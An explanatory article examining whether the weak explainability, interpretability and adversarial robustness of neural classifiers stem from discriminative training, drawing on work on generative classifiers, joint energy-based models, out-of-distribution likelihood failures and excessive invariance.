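# The claim that poor explainability, interpretability and adversarial robustness come from an overemphasis on discriminative learning

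## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers usually train by showing them labelled examples and adjusting them until they give the right label a high probability. This is called discriminative learning. It has produced very accurate classifiers, but they have some persistent faults. They give no reasons for their answers, and people who look inside them struggle to work out what the parts do. Someone who knows how can also make them give a completely wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice.

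Some researchers think poor explainability, interpretability and adversarial robustness all come from the training goal. A network that learns only which label goes with which input doesn't have to learn what the inputs themselves are like, and they think this makes it opaque and easy to fool. They propose generative learning, in which the model also learns the distribution of the inputs.

### Two ways to model labelled data

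Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of the two occurring together, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

The bar means "given". So $p(y|x)$ answers the question "how likely is 'cat', given this photograph?", while $p(x|y)$ answers "how likely is this photograph, among photographs of cats?". The term $p(x)$ is the probability of the photograph whatever its label, and $p(y)$ is how common the label is. (For images, $p(x)$ is usually a density rather than a probability, so it can be larger than 1.)

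A discriminative model is a model of $p(y|x)$ and nothing else. A generative model is a model of $p(x)$, $p(x|y)$ or the whole joint distribution. A generative classifier learns $p(x|y)$ for each class and then gets to the label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

If cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has density 0.006 under "cat" and 0.002 under "dog", the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.75.

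A hybrid model learns both to predict labels and to model the inputs, typically with one network whose features serve both purposes. One kind, the joint energy-based model (JEM), uses the logits of an ordinary classifier (its class scores before conversion to probabilities) to define an unnormalised joint distribution over inputs and labels.

"Generative" has an older and wider meaning here than it has in "generative AI". As *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) points out, classic Bayesian networks count as generative because they model $p(x,y)$ and can in principle produce new samples from it. A simple statistical spam filter can be a generative model in this sense, even though it is used to classify emails rather than write them. Conversely, a generative adversarial network, a well-known type of image generator, produces pictures but can't compute $p(x)$ for a given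 picture, so it can't serve as a generative classifier as it stands.

### Why discriminative learning came to dominate

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, trace the habit of treating $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ as separate problems to advice from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. Vapnik (1999) wrote in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that someone with limited data should "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". In other words, someone who wants labels should learn a rule for assigning them directly, without first estimating how the data are distributed.

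His reason was the amount of data that each job needs. Density estimation is "ill-posed", meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. A density is the slope of the cumulative distribution, but a finite sample gives that distribution only as a staircase, whose slope is zero nearly everywhere. Vapnik's example has two classes that each follow a normal distribution in $n$ dimensions. Estimating the densities requires two means and two $n \times n$ covariance matrices, and leads to a quadratic rule with $n(n+3)/2$ coefficients. A linear rule needs about $n$. Even for an image of 16 by 16 pixels, the quadratic rule has 33,152 coefficients, while the linear rule has about 256. The quadratic rule also uses the inverses of the covariance matrices, so the estimates of those matrices have to be very accurate.

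Vapnik granted that anyone who knows the densities can use them to solve various other problems. His maxim is advice for solving one given problem, and the problem he had in mind was making few classification errors. For someone who also wants to know whether an input is unusual, the density may be worth estimating.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, tested whether the general preference for discriminative learning was justified even on accuracy by comparing two classifiers that differ in little except the training goal. Naive Bayes, the generative one, assumes that the features of an input are independent once the label is known. It estimates each feature's probability by counting, for example, what share of spam and what share of ordinary email contain the word "prize". Logistic regression, the discriminative one, gives every word a weight and picks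 the weights that label the training emails best. With yes-or-no features, both classifiers add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold, so a difference in accuracy has to come from how they set the weights.

With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear rule, while naive Bayes may converge to a worse one if its independence assumption is false. But logistic regression can need a number of examples proportional to the number of features $n$, while naive Bayes can get close to its own final error, which may be higher, with a number that grows only like $\log n$. Naive Bayes makes each of its $2n$ estimates from a separate count, and the chance that a given estimate is off by more than a fixed amount shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so on the order of $\log n$ examples are enough to make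 all of them accurate at once.

The $\log n$ result requires that neither label be too rare and that the total seldom fall so close to the threshold that small errors flip the answer. The second condition holds, for instance, if most features carry some information about the label and the independence assumption is true. Ng and Jordan then ran both methods on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. As predicted, naive Bayes mostly did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it with more. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, where logistic regression presumably had too few examples to catch up.

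So a field with plenty of labelled data had good reason to use discriminative models. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, agreed, but pointed out that labels are often expensive while unlabelled inputs are cheap, and that a purely discriminative model cannot use unlabelled inputs. They proposed a blend in which the model has one set of parameters for $p(y|x)$, another for $p(x)$, and a prior that pulls the two sets together. If the prior forces the two sets to be equal, the result is an ordinary generative model. If the prior treats them as independent, unlabelled inputs have no influence on how the model predicts labels, and the model is discriminative.

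In their toy test, each class had 200 points, only two of them labelled, and a setting between the generative and discriminative extremes did best. The generative extreme modelled the elongated clusters as round and drew its boundary at right angles to the correct one. The discriminative extreme used only the four labelled points and missed the shape of the clusters. This is a good argument for using hybrids to improve accuracy when labels are scarce, but it doesn't address explanations or adversarial attacks.

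Thiry and Guth have since extended Ng and Jordan's comparison to deep networks. They write the expected error of a classifier trained on $n$ examples as roughly $b + v/n$, where $b$ is the error that remains with unlimited data and $v$ measures how many examples the classifier needs to approach it. The discriminative classifier always has the lower or equal $b$. If the model family contains the true distribution, the generative one has the lower or equal $v$. Simple models fit badly, so $b$ matters more. For large, flexible networks, Thiry and Guth expect $v$ to matter more, which would favour the generative classifier. They add that the formula holds only in the limit of many examples and that the terms it drops could be enormous in high dimensions. Their argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that Vapnik's advice still applies to deep networks, but does not prove that it doesn't.

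### The three problems

Explainability is the ability to give a person the reasons for a particular output. For example, an applicant may ask why a bank's model rejected their loan application. The usual tools explain an output after the model has produced it, for instance by marking the parts of the input that mattered most. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2021) object that these explanations vary with the tool and are not guaranteed to reflect what the classifier actually does.

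Interpretability is the ability to understand how a model works internally. An engineer might want to know whether some unit in an animal classifier responds to pointed ears or to the grass behind the animal. A decision can be explained without this understanding. For example, a bank might correctly tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, even if no one understands the network that made it. But authors in this literature often don't distinguish explainability from interpretability. Mackowiak and colleagues, for example, count readable internal features as part of explainability.

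Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone tampers with the input. An adversarial example might be a photograph of a cat with a faint pattern of noise added, which a classifier labels "dog" even though a person still sees a cat.

The attacker works under a size limit, since with no limit they could simply swap in a picture of a dog. Write $\delta$ for the change, $\epsilon$ for the limit and $L$ for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The attacker looks for

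$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The bars stand for a measure of size. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, with a limit such as 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Another is the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. To find $\delta$, an attacker who has the network's weights computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights as in training. The gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a much stronger attack because it takes many small steps, moving the image back within the limit whenever a step goes past it.

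The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, the engineer attacks the current network and trains it on the resulting images with their correct labels. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) calls this the most successful defence, but notes that the robust classifier tends to be less accurate on unaltered images. A classifier trained this way is still discriminative, so any robustness it gains does not come from a model of $p(x)$.

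Robustness is easy to overestimate. A defence may only make the gradients useless, for example by adding randomness to the network, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. If the network is randomised, the tester can average the gradient over many runs. If the classifier rejects inputs with low $p(x)$, the tester can search for a change that flips the label and keeps $p(x)$ high. Some generative classifiers compute $p(x|y)$ by random sampling, so if an off-the-shelf attack rarely succeeds against one of them, that is weak evidence of robustness.

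### The claim in three parts

"These problems come from an overemphasis on discriminative learning" bundles together three statements:

- Information: $p(y|x)$ lacks information that solving the problems requires.
- Cause: training for $p(y|x)$ alone produces the problems.
- Cure: adding a generative part removes them, or at least makes them much smaller.

One of these statements can be true without the others. For example, aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin, and $p(x)$ could be real information that doesn't help against an attacker. The full version of the claim, which applies all three statements to all three problems, seems to have no founding text, and different people argue for different parts of it.

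Advocates of deep generative modelling sometimes illustrate the argument about information with a drawing. It shows a cluster of orange points, a cluster of blue points, and a black cross on the blue side, far from all the points. A discriminative model labels the cross "blue" with near certainty because it is far from the boundary. A model that includes $p(x)$ gives the cross a very low probability, so $p(x, \text{blue})$ is low too, and the user has a reason to distrust the label. The same advocates point to adversarial noise as a sign that networks trained on $p(y|x)$ lack any semantic understanding of images, and hypothesise that discriminative models are not enough for good decisions. The drawing is convincing about unfamiliar inputs, but it's less clear that it applies to adversarial attacks, since an adversarial image lies very close to a real one, unlike the cross.

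Mackowiak and colleagues illustrate the same idea with two photographs. One has densities of 6.3 under "cat" and 6.1 under "dog", and the other, an unrelated image, has 0.014 and 0.017. Bayes' rule turns both pairs into a nearly even split, so someone who sees only $p(y|x)$ cannot tell an image that fits both classes from one that fits neither.

In the introduction to a thesis, Tonnaer argues that discriminative training encourages a network to discard everything that doesn't help predict the label. The remaining features need not match any concept a person would use, and some are shortcuts, meaning cues that work on the training data but fail elsewhere.

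In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training is slow (typically 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training) and does not address "the root cause of adversarial vulnerability: the lack of model interpretability". Earlier in the same introduction, they say only that the vulnerability "partly stems" from opacity. They revised the paper in December 2025 under a new title, *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*. In its abstract, they still attribute the vulnerability to the opacity of black-box models.

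They argue that discriminative training makes models opaque, and that opacity makes them vulnerable to attack. A discriminative model learns boundaries between classes, so an attacker only has to push an input across one. A generative classifier learns what each class looks like, and they think it is harder to make an input fit the distribution of the wrong class. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) likewise treats robustness as a by-product of interpretability.

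There is evidence that robustness can lead to interpretability, rather than the reverse. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes the features of image classifiers easier for people to interpret, even with no generative part in the model. With other kinds of data, adversarial training can fail to improve interpretability and may even make explanations less faithful. The correlation that Zhao and colleagues report between robustness and interpretability is also partly a result of how they measure them, because one of their measures counts a model as more interpretable if a larger change is needed to fool it.

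Researchers who propose generative classifiers as a remedy generally make more careful claims than this one. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, noted that most work on robustness looked only at discriminative classifiers. They proposed a "deep Bayes" classifier, which extends naive Bayes by replacing its counts with deep generative models. Mackowiak and colleagues define trustworthiness as explainability plus robustness and consider generative classifiers a promising basis for both, but they report that some of the robustness found on simpler images did not carry over to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Generative Robust Classification* argues that its generative classifier is more interpretable than a discriminative one, based on the images it generates. But a robust generative classifier must give low density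 to strange inputs even when an attacker has tuned them to score high, and the paper concedes that existing density models cannot do this. It therefore uses adversarial training on the generative classifier too.

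## What can a model of the joint distribution tell us that a classifier cannot?

Anyone who has the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ also has the classifier. Summing over the labels gives the density of the input, and dividing by that density gives the label probabilities:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y}p(x,y), \qquad p(y|x)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

A classifier's $p(y|x)$ does not determine the joint distribution. Because $p(x,y)=p(y|x)\,p(x)$, the same $p(y|x)$ is compatible with any $p(x)$, and each choice of $p(x)$ gives a different joint distribution.

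### An example with two bell curves

Take a single feature $x$ and two equally common classes, A and B. In both classes $x$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, but the mean is −1 in A and 1 in B. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(B|x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}, \qquad p(x)=\tfrac12\varphi(x+1)+\tfrac12\varphi(x-1)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Here are three inputs:

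| $x$ | $p(B\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.9999999 | 0.000000000005 |

The classifier is far more confident at 8 than at 1. But 8 is seven standard deviations from the nearer mean, with a density of about 5 in a trillion, so a sensible user would suspect a broken sensor. The classifier's confidence is justified if the 8 came from A or B, since the odds are then almost 9 million to one in favour of B. However, its probabilities for A and B have to add up to 1, so it can't assign any probability to the 8 having come from neither.

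If the means are instead −4 and 4 and the variance is 4, the formula for $p(B|x)$ is exactly the same, but 8 is now an ordinary input, only two standard deviations from the mean of B and with a density of about 0.013. Someone who has only the classifier can't tell which of the two cases they are in, so they can't tell whether an 8 is ordinary or extremely unlikely.

The joint distribution also shows whether a label is uncertain because the input fits both classes or because it fits neither. Suppose a second feature follows a standard normal distribution in both classes. It carries no information about the label, so the classifier ignores it and gives each class a probability of 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (0, 7). But the density is about 0.1 at (0, 0), which fits both classes, and about 2 × 10⁻¹² at (0, 7), which fits neither. The two photographs that Mackowiak and colleagues used differ in the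 same way.

Real networks do confuse these cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the uncertainty of ImageNet classifiers could be used to distinguish photographs that show several kinds of object, where doubt about the label is reasonable, from out-of-distribution ones, which show classes absent from the training data. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The classifiers got only about 0.6.

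They also trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features scored 0.537. The training had not rewarded the network for learning how dogs differ from cats. This is good evidence for the information part of the claim, since no detector can recover a difference that the features don't contain.

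Missing features are another case where $p(y|x)$ isn't enough. Suppose $x$ has two parts and only $x_1$ is known. With the joint distribution, one can sum out the other part (or integrate, if it is continuous):

$$p(y|x_1)=\frac{\int p(x_1,x_2,y)\,dx_2}{\sum_{y'}\int p(x_1,x_2,y')\,dx_2}$$

A classifier for $p(y|x_1,x_2)$ can't do this, because averaging its answers correctly requires $p(x_2|x_1)$. For example, suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the original bell-curve example. A classifier might well split the weight between them and compute $1/(1+e^{-(x_1+x_2)})$. If $x_1=1$ and $x_2$ is missing, filling in the average value of 0 gives 0.73, while the right answer is still 0.88. Filling in 1 would give the right answer, but that requires knowing that the features are copies, which is information about $p(x_2|x_1)$.

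In naive Bayes, summing out a missing feature just means leaving out its term. In a deep model of images, the integral over missing pixels can be very hard to compute, so having the joint distribution doesn't make the answer cheap. (The same problem comes up when people explain a prediction by removing features.)

### The freedom in the logits

A neural network with logits $f(x)[y]$, one for each class, turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes nothing:

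$$\frac{e^{f(x)[y]+g(x)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f(x)[y]}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)[y']}}=p(y|x)$$

Adding the same value $g(x)$ to every logit leaves $p(y|x)$ unchanged, whatever the function $g$. The ordinary training loss depends only on $p(y|x)$, so it constrains the differences between the logits but not their overall level at each input, which depends on incidental details of architecture and optimisation.

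In the bell-curve example, the logits $-x$ for A and $x$ for B give the right classifier. Their exponentials add up to 3.1 at $x=1$ and 2,981 at $x=8$. Anyone who took this sum for a density would conclude that 8 is nearly a thousand times as likely as 1. But subtract $x^2/2$ from both logits, and they become

$$f(x)[A]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(x+1)^2, \qquad f(x)[B]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(x-1)^2$$

The classifier is unchanged, but the sum of the exponentials is now proportional to the true density. An ordinary classifier can therefore also represent a model of $p(x)$, but training it to predict labels doesn't make it learn one.

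### How a JEM uses this freedom

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed to train that unused level of the logits. Their joint energy-based model has the same architecture as a classifier and defines

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

Dividing one by the other cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax classifier. The number $Z$ is the normalising constant, which makes the joint distribution add up to 1:

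$$Z=\sum_{y}\int e^{f(x)[y]}\,dx$$

For the bell curves, calculus gives $Z\approx 8.27$. For a network there is no such formula, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Comparing two images under one finished model doesn't require $Z$, because it is the same for both. But $Z$ depends on the weights, so it makes training harder.

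The training goal splits into two parts, $\log p(x,y)=\log p(y|x)+\log p(x)$. The first part is ordinary classifier training. For the second, define the energy $E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}$, which is low where the density is high. With $\theta$ for the weights, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\!\left[\frac{\partial E(x')}{\partial\theta}\right]-\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

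The last term lowers the energy of a real training image. The other term raises the energy of images $x'$ drawn from the model's distribution, which keeps the network from lowering the energy everywhere. When the model's images are distributed like the real ones, the two terms cancel on average and learning stops. $Z$ no longer appears in the formula, but using the formula requires drawing samples from the model.

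Langevin sampling does this roughly. It starts from some image $x_0$, often random noise, and repeats

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{\alpha}{2}\frac{\partial E(x_i)}{\partial x_i}+\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha)$$

Each step moves the pixels towards lower energy and adds a little noise. Without the noise, the image would settle at the nearest low point. With enough small steps, images appear with the frequencies the model assigns them. Grathwohl and colleagues took only 20 steps per update. To compensate, they kept 10,000 earlier samples in a buffer and usually continued from one of them, but started from fresh noise 5% of the time. They also chose the step size and the noise separately, which makes training faster but the samples less faithful.

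Because the samples are only approximate, so is the gradient for $p(x)$. The researchers split the goal into $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$ to keep the gradient for $p(y|x)$ exact. When they trained the same network through $p(x|y)$ instead, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

The method is computationally demanding and unstable. Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as a full step of ordinary training, and Grathwohl and colleagues write that their models regularly diverged and had to be restarted with other settings. Sustek (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, attributes the instability to the generated samples, which are often so poor that real and generated images produce gradients of very different sizes. *No MCMC for me* (2020) replaces Langevin sampling with a separately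 trained sampler. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the computation manageable on ImageNet by training their JEMs on compressed codes from another network rather than on pixels.

### Do learned densities recognise unfamiliar inputs?

If a model has learned $p(x)$, it should give a low density to inputs unlike its training data. Christopher Bishop suggested using densities to detect such inputs as early as 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea on modern networks in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and were surprised to find that it can fail.

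Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image into a list of numbers that should look like Gaussian noise. The image's density is the density of that noise times a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image. This lets a flow compute the density exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers from Google Street View.

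Their unit was bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. This difference of about one bit applies to each of 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house number is about $10^{994}$ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image, the kind of image the model had learned from.

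Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained to model. The same failure appeared with other datasets. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and models trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. The failure goes only one way, though, since a Glow trained on house numbers does give lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Of all the inputs tested, images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood.

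### Why the likelihoods come out backwards

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a statistical explanation. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Points near the centre of a bell curve have a higher density than typical points, and something similar seems to happen here. The team derived the effect for a simplified version of Glow, using a fairly crude approximation. They also confirmed the prediction that making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raises their likelihood.

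High dimensions make this much worse. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, about $10^{667}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet practically no samples fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$. Statisticians call the region that holds nearly all the probability the typical set. An out-of-distribution image could have a higher density than any training image even though the model would practically never generate it.

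*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains how this can happen even far from the training data. Probability is density times volume, so a region with a million times the density but a trillionth of the volume holds a millionth of the probability. Simple images can vary in fewer independent ways than complicated ones, so they can occupy a region with almost no volume, and the model can give that region very high density while assigning it almost no probability. The paper's method therefore accepts an image as familiar only if its density is high and the model also allows it to vary in many directions. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.94, but against CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, only from 0.39 to 0.66.

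Another explanation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Write $P$ for the familiar distribution, $Q$ for the unfamiliar one, $P_\theta$ for the model and $H$ for entropy. The average advantage in log-likelihood of familiar inputs is

$$D(Q\|P_\theta)-D(P\|P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

where $D$ measures how badly the model fits each distribution. A good model makes $D(P\|P_\theta)$ small and $D(Q\|P_\theta)$ large. But if the unfamiliar images are much simpler, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is negative and can outweigh both. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested this by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, was enough to bring the AUROC from near 0 to almost 1. The pictures still showed the same house numbers, so the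 likelihood was plainly not tracking what they depict.

These accounts are largely compatible, but researchers dispute whether the models are just badly fitted. Zhang and colleagues think they are, according to *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026). Kamkari and colleagues disagree, because their flows also gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the flows had generated themselves. This is a strong objection, since a model fits its own samples perfectly. Poor fit may still explain why the spikes occur on house numbers in particular. Earlier work found that flows mainly capture fine local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image share. *Machine Learning* (2025) makes the related point that likelihood training is most sensitive to the directions in which the data vary least.

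The most fundamental problem, which even a perfect model would have, is that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. In the bell-curve example, relabeling the axis could shrink the stretch around 8 by a factor of a trillion and leave the stretch around 1 unchanged. The density at 8 would then rise to about 5, well above the 0.23 at 1, even though the probability of every event, and the label probabilities, would stay the same. So low density means "unfamiliar" only relative to a choice of coordinates, and there is no particular reason to think pixel values are the right choice.

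### Typicality tests and recent detectors

If typical inputs don't have the highest density, an obvious fix is to reject inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. A typicality test does this by measuring how far the log-likelihood of an input is from the average for the training data. It works on the famous example but not in general. Kim and Yoon compared several methods on the same flow, with these AUROCs (the first dataset in each pair is the familiar one):

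| Method | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Feature similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The typicality test does worse than guessing on the faces. It detects only unusual likelihoods, and many of the faces have likelihoods close to the average for CIFAR-10.

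Kim and Yoon's method has some of the best recent scores for likelihood-based detection. It runs each test image through a network pretrained on ImageNet and finds the most similar training image. It then adds noise to the test image, with more noise for lower similarity, and takes the flow's likelihood of the result. But the similarity score does slightly better without the flow, as the last row shows. When Kim and Yoon replaced the image entirely with noise of the chosen strength, the AUROC on the house numbers rose to 0.994. In effect, the flow's likelihood measures how much noise they added. They don't claim to beat the similarity score on these datasets. In a separate test with an artificially weakened similarity score, the flow improved detection from about 0.76 to about 0.8, but only on models of house numbers, where the plain likelihood already gets 0.995 or more.

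Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead changed the coordinates by training a diffusion model on the internal features of an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, the density then gave an AUROC of 0.87 on unfamiliar images similar to the training images and 0.92 on very different ones, about the same as the classifier's own (rescaled) confidence, at 0.88 and 0.91. For ImageNet-200, the density scored only 0.52 and 0.64, against 0.84 and 0.91 for the confidence. They suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes. A single bell curve fitted to the same features did better, at 0.71 and 0.77, so something clearly went wrong in the learning.

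JEMs fit the same pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, Grathwohl and colleagues got 0.67 from the density of their JEM, 0.05 from Glow's, and 0.93 from the confidence of a plain classifier. Although $p(y|x)$ mathematically contains no information about $p(x)$, a trained network is often less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and on this test that side effect detected them better than either learned density did.

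A more promising idea is to keep the density model but ignore the density it assigns. Bomatter and colleagues run an image backwards through a flow to get 3,072 numbers, and test whether these look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They report that this consistently beats both likelihood and typicality across pairs of datasets. They also warn that such comparisons can depend on how the images are resized. An earlier detector scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones, but 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk, apparently because it had learned to detect blur. The field hasn't settled on a fix. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still starts from the same paradox, and objects that the usual remedies reduce the model to one or a few numbers.

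### Which gaps are mathematical?

The label probabilities $p(y|x)$ don't determine the density of the inputs, the predictions from incomplete inputs, or whether an input fits both classes or neither, and a larger network or more labels can't change that. A joint model can provide all three, but only as well as it has learned the density. Summing out a missing feature mostly uses the density near the training data, and the answer doesn't depend on the units of the features. The failures on house numbers are therefore little evidence about how well a joint model can do this. Judging whether a strange image fits any class is harder, because it relies on the density far from the training data.

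Even a perfect model of the joint distribution can't determine whether an input came from somewhere else. That depends on the ratio $p(x|\text{elsewhere})/p(x)$, as Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Ranking inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below 0 ranks smaller values as more familiar and gets 0.92, the best possible AUROC. Järve and colleagues prove that density is the optimal score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, but images of house numbers aren't, and a spread that is even in one set of coordinates can be uneven in another. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably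 therefore requires an assumption about what they will be like.

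## Does training only to predict labels create adversarial examples?

Discriminative models don't learn $p(x)$, but that alone doesn't explain adversarial examples. Bayes' rule turns a perfect model of the joint distribution into the same $p(y|x)$ that a perfect discriminative model would learn directly. The two would give the same label to every altered image, so an attacker would do equally well against either, unless the generative one also used $p(x)$ to reject suspicious inputs. This doesn't hold for inputs with a density of exactly zero, where the data don't determine $p(y|x)$. If training for labels causes adversarial examples, it must do so by making networks learn an inaccurate $p(y|x)$.

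There is good evidence that ordinary networks fall short in this way. But one discriminative method largely avoids the problem, and an attacker can fool one perfect generative classifier almost every time.

### Information that a network can leave out

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) blame this vulnerability on the training goal. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a few features predict the label well, using more features hardly lowers the loss. The network can therefore end up insensitive to changes that matter a great deal to a person, which Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance.

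Their simplest example has two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, one on a small sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. The right way to tell them apart is by their distance from the centre. A classifier that ignores one coordinate when computing this distance can still reach perfect accuracy, because a single coordinate contributes very little to the distance of a typical point. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only that coordinate, and the classifier's answer will stay the same.

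They built an invertible network to see what real networks leave out. Like Glow, it turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. A fixed part of the list, $z_s$, holds the logits, which determine the label, and the rest, $z_n$, plays no role in classification. The design loses little accuracy. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a common network, and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50.

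The attack combines $z_s$ from one image with $z_n$ from another and runs the network backwards. The result looks like the second image but has exactly the logits of the first, so the network gives it the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. This worked for almost any pair of images. An approximate version also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152, where the team adjusted one image's pixels by gradient descent until its logits matched those of another.

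On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unused numbers were as informative as the logits. A separate classifier that had only $z_n$ to go on made 0.34% errors on test images, while the network's own logits gave 0.39%. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, an invertible network satisfies

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n|z_s)$$

The last term is whatever $z_n$ reveals about the label beyond what the logits do.

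Cross-entropy rewards a high $I(y;z_s)$ but does not penalise a high $I(y;z_n)$, so $z_s$ and $z_n$ can both contain the same information about the label. If an attacker corrupts that information in $z_s$, the network does not use the copy in $z_n$.

The team therefore changed the loss by adding a second classifier that predicts the label from $z_n$ and training the network to increase that classifier's error. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed at 0.38%. Changing $z_n$ now altered the style of a digit but no longer turned it into another digit.

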